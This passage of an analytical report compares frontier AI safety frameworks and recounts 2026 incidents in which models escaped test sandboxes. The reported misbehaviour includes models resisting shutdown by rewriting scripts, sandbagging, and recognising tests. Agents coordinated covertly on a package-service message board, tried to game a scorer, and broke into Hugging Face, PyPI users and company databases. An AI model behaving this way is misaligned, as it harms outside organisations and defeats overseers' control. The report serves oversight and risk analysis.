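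More reviews won't fully solve the problem if there is little solid evidence to review. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence themselves and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check their judgement. Amodei's plan to give embedded evaluators access similar to employees' could help them produce that evidence, but how much they can publish also depends on what Anthropic allows.

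### When a model suspects a test

Much of the evidence about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, comes from tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its August report. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that in the institute's tests a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

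A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own measure comes closer to capturing whether that suspicion affects behaviour. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal workings, and a judge then scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did so in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post's main complaint, which is fair, is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

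Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. Ordinarily they could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of the scenarios, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. From those 40, testers can rule out only misbehavior rates above roughly 7% with the same confidence. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because a model can suspect a test without writing the suspicion down. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 1,000 results count. Testers therefore need to measure that consistency, for instance by running matched scenarios that differ mainly in how much they look like tests.

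Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they recreated an AISI cyber evaluation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the task. In the simulated versions, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic's own incidents support the recommendation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that entered real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

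Good test results are much harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but that they disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. A risk report needs to establish which explanation is correct before citing the improvement as evidence of alignment.

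Developers could rely less on tests and more on monitoring models in use, typically by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's testing suggests monitoring is getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

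## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

OpenAI still promises in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to stop developing a model that is too dangerous. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026. The OpenAI framework is the second version of a policy first published in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company sets alerts a little below each dangerous level so that staff have time to prepare. Both companies have since had real alarms, the most serious at OpenAI in August 2026, 27 days before it released the model concerned.

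### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI closely tracks three categories of capability that meet its criteria. The capability must plausibly be able to cause severe harm, tests must be able to measure it, the danger must be new compared with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

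| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |
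| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Fully automates AI research, for example by keeping progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months |

A model rated High in any of the three categories needs stronger security. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release. If it is rated High in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

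If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This condition is weak, because a company can specify a safeguard well before building it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, notes that the policy leaves these safeguards undefined. OpenAI expected to update the policy before any of its models reached the Critical level.

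OpenAI is also studying five dangers that have no thresholds yet, including self-replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test). OpenAI's safeguards have to withstand a model's ability to undermine them only if the model is also High or Critical in a tracked category.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best tools available. They decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold, and treat the result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If the result is unclear, they can order a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.

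The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group reads one report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a threshold, another on the safeguards and the residual risk. It then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides.

The chief executive's side also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them, so that they cannot "filibuster" a release. The policy lets a board committee demand reports and lets the board reverse a decision, but it doesn't require either to approve a release beforehand. The structure at least makes clear who is responsible.

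It is less clear who does the testing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### When a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm the release. It must then ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

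Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 95% of dangerous biology requests, and the filter on a rival's equally capable model stops 40%. A terrorist would presumably choose the rival's model, so OpenAI could argue that weakening its own filter to 60% would add little danger and block fewer legitimate biologists. But the rival may strengthen its filter a month later, leaving OpenAI with the weaker one. If every careful developer adopts the same clause, the least careful developer effectively sets the standard, because the others need only be somewhat more protective than that developer.

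Google DeepMind gives itself more discretion. It can treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to think its own release adds little risk, and it can accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. It doesn't promise to announce when it does either.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements. It serves as the framework that California's SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The Preparedness Framework remains in force.

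For biology and cybersecurity, the legal document repeats the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word as tiers 2 and 3. The definition of harm is much broader, however, and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The document also covers two risks that have no tracked category of their own in the older policy:

- **Loss of control** has three tiers, most of them exploratory. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including by software that monitors its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is escaping human control.
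- **Harmful manipulation** has no defined tiers. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release deals with it better than tests beforehand.

The Code calls for signatories to define measurable tiers for all four risks it names, so OpenAI either does not meet this provision for manipulation or has given the AI Office information it has not published.

Its triggers for lighter tests also come rather late. The examples are the release of an updated model, which comes at the end of development, and a reason to believe that a model's risks have changed, which requires someone to suspect a change already.

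According to the legal document, OpenAI has followed the good practice of treating models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, for instance, it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time.

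### Astra, the first Critical model

Six months later OpenAI applied the same precaution at the next level, Critical, to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and the judgement of experts.

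| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced the alarm, tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls |
| 18 August | Reported that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
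| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted |

The proof came from several tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two unreported flaws. In an expert-led test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file.

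OpenAI had also improved the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is large, but much still depends on other safeguards, such as the software that screens conversations and the limits on who gets access. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 36% chance of getting past the model at least once.

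In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol pursued those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later added that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

After promising to halt, OpenAI paused part of the work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. It could argue that it kept the promise because it had specified suitable safeguards by then, which is all the wording requires. The delay in the promised update to the Preparedness Framework is harder to defend. Eleven days after the alarm, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. In late September, more than three weeks after the release, the company was still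 working on a framework for its new practices. The precaution worked, and OpenAI accepted real delays because of it, but the company decided what Critical required while it was already handling a Critical model.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each comes with a recommended level of security for the model's weights, with higher levels meant to stop more capable thieves. Google DeepMind bases these security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research institute.

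| Critical capability level | What the model does | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm | 2+ |
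| Research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Research automation | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't quantify "severe", whereas OpenAI's definition refers to thousands of people. It also identifies the decision-makers only as "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement but finds the new governance section thin and the reliance on internal judgement too great. That seems fair, since readers of OpenAI's policy can tell which office would have approved a release that went wrong.

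**Manipulation.** Google DeepMind added the manipulation level in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that it concerns people who misuse a persuasive model over the course of its interactions with others. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework that April, saying the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm.

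**Misalignment.** Version 3.0 also expanded the protocols for models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. Version 3.1 added a lower "tracked" level for such models. A model reaches this level when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it will significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the danger, including from risky internal uses such as automating AI research. If the residual risk from internal use is too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

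### Alert thresholds and the cyber alarm of 2025

Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a critical capability level. Each level has an alert threshold slightly below it, which is meant to identify models that might reach the level before the next full assessment.

When a model passes an alert threshold, staff estimate how far it is from the critical level and write a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. If they conclude that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, they may instead plan to move the alert threshold. This is sometimes justified, because an easy test can trigger an alert too soon, but the company making that judgment also wants to release the model.

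In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. It could release the model in the meantime, since an alert by itself doesn't block a release. Early warnings should work this way, with staff preparing for the next model while the current one is still below the critical level. This was an easier case than Astra, which had already crossed OpenAI's threshold when the company's alert went off.

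### What a safety case has to show

Before general release, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. The safety case has to explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, so a list of results is not sufficient.

A safety case for a model at the cyber level might run like this:

1. **Claim.** Releasing the model to the public won't materially increase severe cyberattacks.
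2. **Routes to harm.** An attacker could trick the model into helping, open many accounts or steal the weights.
3. **Evidence.** In tests, the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, and monitoring stops 90% of the remainder in time.
4. **Residual risk.** One request in 1,000 succeeds, so 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes. The case has to explain why ten is acceptable.
5. **Conditions.** The argument fails if the two safeguards tend to fail together, for example because one trick defeats both.

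The last step needs the closest review because it multiplies the two failure rates. This is valid only if the failures are independent, and they may not be, since attackers share tricks that work.

For misuse risks, Google DeepMind requires a safety case only before external release. Further development and internal use can continue without one because the company thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by its own staff. Models that can accelerate or automate AI research also need a safety case before high-risk internal use.

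OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. This documentation would cover an earlier period that Google DeepMind's safety cases mostly leave out, but the proposal is not yet a rule. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI ability brings surprises that aviation and nuclear power don't face.

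### What governments hear, and what happens after an incident

Google DeepMind "aims" to inform the appropriate authorities if a model that has reached a critical capability level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may share the test results and its plans for reducing the risk. The framework sets no deadline for informing authorities and covers only unmitigated risks, so a government might never hear about a model whose safeguards the company considers adequate.

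The Preparedness Framework contains no general promise to warn governments. OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major releases and information on the safeguards for any model beyond High. It also consults the US government on nuclear risks. In practice, it announced the Astra alarm within a day and said it would let government agencies test the model. In its legal document, OpenAI promises to report incidents within the deadlines set by law. California and the EU also impose such deadlines on Google, regardless of the commitments in its framework.

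OpenAI has published much more about its response to incidents. Under its incident response plan, staff grade an event, contain it, look for the root cause and check whether they have to report the event. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company added monitoring of training and tests that involve tools. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work.

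OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on safeguards that the company described in November. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams another 30 to decide, so almost all the delay comes before the order. The automatic stop removes that delay in the one case where the decision to stop is obvious.

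In September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also set up a new process for reporting safety problems internally. However, the 2025 version of its framework gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous adversarial testing. Such testing is a good way to find faults in safeguards, but it doesn't teach anyone how to respond in an emergency.

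Google DeepMind's framework has no comparable procedure. Staff can revise a risk assessment or a safety case in response to an incident, and the framework lists a round-the-clock response team as an example of security at level 2+. Google may well have detailed plans elsewhere, but since Gemini also entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, the framework should specify who stops a test and how quickly.

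### Does an alert leave enough time?

An alert threshold has to allow for both the time between tests and the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose the critical level is 80 points on some test and scores rise by 3 points a month. The company tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold, and the company learns two months later that scores have passed it by nearly 6 points. Scores rise another 12 points while staff build the safeguards. The threshold therefore has to be at least 18 points below the critical level, or no higher than 62.

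If a new training method doubled the rate to 6 points a month, the first alert might come at 74, one month before the critical level. Daily testing would give an earlier alert, but scores would still rise from 62 to 80 in three months, and the safeguards take four months to build. Google DeepMind allows for faster progress by testing more often or moving its alert thresholds. In this example, only lowering the threshold or building safeguards faster would leave enough time.

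Progress between models is also less smooth than this. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to a Critical one in about six months, and Sol, the model before Astra, was still at High. An alert based on Sol could have given OpenAI reason to prepare, but it probably would not have shown that the next model would reach Critical.

Some thresholds are designed to be met only after AI research has already accelerated. OpenAI's threshold for a fivefold increase in research speed requires the increase to last several months, and Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires a model to have already sped up AI progress. Better models may exist by the time staff confirm that either threshold has been met. OpenAI partly addresses this delay by adding an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist.

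The tests may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was following instructions, but a model that chose to sandbag could keep its score below any alert threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. If the margin for doubt is large enough, they would treat a model as dangerous before any test proves that it is, as OpenAI did with Astra.

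A well-placed alert would have given OpenAI more notice, but OpenAI gained most of its time to strengthen Astra's safeguards by pausing work and delaying the release. A developer can gain time this way even after a late alert, if it keeps the model contained and is willing to wait.

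## The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework with yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. It sets yellow lines, which are early-warning indicators much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, and red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the laboratory offers the framework as an example for other developers, so following it is voluntary.

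Version 2.0 of the framework came out in July 2026. In November, Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) added a companion for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI gained time by holding back Astra, but a developer can't recall weights it has already published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the yellow and red lines of version 2.0 and changes what a developer has to do before release.

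### What a developer does in each zone

The two lines create three zones. The idea of a yellow line goes back to the 2024 paper *Towards AI-45° Law*. Its title refers to the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability, where the two grow at the same pace. The paper proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and much stricter assurance for models above it.

| Zone | Any frontier model | Open-weight model |
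|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for problems. Even a copy without its safeguards must pose an acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and obtain authorisation | Restrict or stage the release, for example by admitting vetted researchers first |
| Red | Restrict development and deployment | Suspend the release and reassess |

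In version 2.0, a developer manages a model in the yellow zone by checking who its users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing how customers deploy the model. The yellow zone changes most for open models, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can avoid all three measures.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is an example of a staged release. The company cited the model's potential for misuse and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could still have kept the weights private if a partner had found something alarming in the first weeks.

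### One ability, several levels of risk

A red line is an outcome, so a test score alone can't show that a model has crossed it. Assessors consider three things together: the deployment setting, the threat source (whoever or whatever could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do without extra safeguards). The threat source can be a criminal, but in AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's online summary, it can also be an operator's mistake or a model's own tendency to undermine control. Tse and colleagues also consider societal resilience, or how much harm a society can withstand and recover from.

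Suppose Heron, the invented agent, can find serious flaws in hospital software. If its developer offers it only to ten security companies, logs their requests and can cancel their accounts, the main danger is a stolen account, and yellow seems about right. If the developer publishes the weights, one skilled team can remove the refusals and post the altered copy for unskilled people to download. Red is then easy to justify, even though Heron's ability is the same in both cases. Resilience matters too, because hospitals that install patches within a week are in much less danger than those that take six months.

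This approach is more realistic than a threshold that ignores the setting, but it is harder to check because Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each dimension. A developer that wants to release Heron could judge the hospitals well prepared, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

### What other people can turn an open model into

Tse and colleagues want developers to assess an open model by what a well-resourced group could make it do with further training. Suppose the yellow line for cyberattacks is completing half the steps of a practice attack. Heron completes 10% because it refuses most of them, and 60% once testers have removed its refusals. A company that hosts Heron itself can argue from the 10% figure as long as its safeguards hold, but if it publishes the weights it has to use the 60% figure, which is over the line.

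Safeguards are often easy to remove. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They consider filtering dangerous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. However, a user can still give the model the missing documents.

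Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing each release with what is already available. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below the frontier needs much less. This saves effort on harmless models, but it can also allow risk to build up through a long series of increases that each look too small to cause alarm. If each of five releases raises the total risk by 4%, the total ends up about 22% higher. They acknowledge the problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

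### Tests for cyberattacks, biology and loss of control

Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory tests models for these dangers and describes the tests in a separate series of technical reports. The February 2026 edition is *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

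For cyber offence, the laboratory distinguishes between AI that helps a person attack and AI that carries out a whole attack by itself. It tests the first with capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. It tests the second with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated environments where the model must find a weakness and build a working attack without help.

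The 2025 framework includes the red line "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". According to Zhang and colleagues, the proposed tests include WMDP-Bio, a quiz on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical laboratory research. The laboratory also asks models to find errors in experimental protocols. Like any quiz, these tests can't show how far a novice would get with the model's help. The red line also doesn't specify how much a model must lower barriers to cross it, though even a good textbook lowers them a little.

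Several tests cover parts of the risk of losing control. Testers check whether a model lies under pressure, deliberately does badly in an evaluation, or copies itself to another machine when someone threatens to terminate it. They also study "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its own memory and tools. AI45Lab's definition of loss of control also includes a gradual decline in human oversight, which tests of a model's behaviour can't detect because the change is in how much people check.

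### How the models scored

The first edition of the laboratory's evaluations, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), put no model in the red zone.

| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model above the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model above the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
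| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

The February 2026 edition covers 13 models released by the end of January. Eight are Chinese, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and two versions of Qwen3. The five American models include GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Liu and colleagues updated the tests in five areas but not in biology and chemistry, where the earlier result was least certain.

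In the cyber puzzles, models quickly solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering. They typically couldn't recover when a first attempt went wrong. The deception results were more worrying, because models trained on data with only 1–5% bad examples became dishonest in unrelated subjects as well. Reminding agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against misevolution.

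Some results were encouraging. A new training method made models harder to manipulate and reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62%. Liu and colleagues also watched OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that talking to other agents may not make an agent less safe.

The cyber results were soon out of date. Six months after this edition, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. A yellow line gives early warning only if someone tests new models before they are in use. A public report that appears every several months is too slow for that, so the developer has to run the tests itself or give an outsider early access.

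### An outside test of a DeepSeek model

Few Chinese developers have made such tests public. In Concordia AI's earlier survey, three of thirteen had published risk evaluation results. A more recent example is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it and paid a fee agreed beforehand, but couldn't revise or veto the findings. METR had less freedom in its October review of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked the review.

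The testers compared the model with its predecessor, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas, but several results still deserve attention:

- In cybersecurity, it can help people find and exploit flaws, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- In biology, it beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help users fix failed experiments or interpret DNA sequences.
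- When attackers adapted their tricks to the model, its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails, meaning extra protections around the model, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.
- Without guardrails, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases to avoid being shut down. With them, it did so in 12%.

In the companion framework published the same month, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The shutdown result is a good reason to reconsider that omission, although the evidence is limited because the model often recognised the shutdown test as a test. People who download this model can run it without guardrails, and doing so in this test more than tripled the rate of shutdown resistance. Tse and colleagues promise to add loss of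 control if the evidence changes.

The evaluation also does not meet the companion's own standard for open models. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, without access to its internal workings. Tse and colleagues write that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, and that developers should also simulate attackers who retrain it. The finding that DeepSeek's model is less dangerous than its rivals therefore applies to the model as tested, and a determined group might draw more dangerous capabilities from it.

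### Why so few Chinese companies have followed

Chinese companies made joint safety commitments in December 2024, and a newer set followed in July 2025. Its signatories promise to assess more thoroughly how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. The commitment is very weak, because a company could keep it by running one more test than last year and would not have to act on a bad result.

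Z.AI has come closest to adopting the Shanghai framework, since it co-wrote the companion and released GLM-5.3 in stages. However, the companion contains recommendations for developers in general, so it does not commit Z.AI to withholding its own next model if that model crosses a red line. Z.AI made that kind of commitment in principle at Seoul.

None of the twelve developers on METR's list of published frameworks is Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China has a growing number of organisations that evaluate AI safety, but that the science of measurement is still relatively immature, both there and around the world. Because the problem is global, it can't explain why Chinese developers are missing from the list.

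Open weights may explain a little more, because many safeguards in existing frameworks depend on controlling access, and a company that publishes its weights can't honestly promise those safeguards. But Meta has released the weights of many models and is still on METR's list. The companion also now gives Chinese developers a version written for their situation, so this excuse is weaker than it was in 2025.

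Incentives probably matter more. A Chinese company has to pass content tests before it offers a chatbot to the public, but publishing a dangerous-capability evaluation doesn't help it get approval and might embarrass it. Support from scientists hasn't changed this. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 leading Chinese and foreign researchers signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which called for red lines. Companies could ignore it without penalty. If regulators made thresholds part of the filing process, as Zhang and colleagues propose, a company without them could no longer release its model to the public.

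## The 2026 incidents in which models broke out of test environments

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and entered other organisations' computer systems. All four companies have published frontier safety frameworks, and such tests are a large part of what these frameworks call for. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer usually turns off the safeguards that stop customers from using it to hack, puts it in a sandbox that should have no internet access, and gives it a puzzle to solve.

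OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to date most of what happened.

| Model | Intrusion in 2026 | What it entered | Developer found out | Developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | 41 servers at Hugging Face | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | A company's production database | 24 July | 30 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 15 systems that installed its package, including a security company's | 24 July | 30 July |
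| Anthropic's internal research model | April or later | One company's web application | 24 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Outside organisations' systems | August | 9 September |

### Two months of signals at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident began during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal service that supplies software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on the same service, asking any agent that had a certain missing file to upload it. Agents that should have been working alone found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this at the time.

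On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. The test ran for another week, until the agents' traffic brought the package service down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

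Agents were back on the internet the next day, with a new board. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer and guessed that Hugging Face might hold clues. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, carried out the investigation. Some agents declined to take part, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. The effort was useless because OpenAI's scorer didn't contain the check the agents were trying to beat.

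Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

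OpenAI's alert came two days later and was about a separate attack on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and on 20 July they linked the two attacks. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually.

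### One contractor and three developers

Irregular, a company that builds and runs hacking tests, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs and halted its cyber tests the same day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents:

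- Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it before PyPI's automatic defences removed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
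- The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

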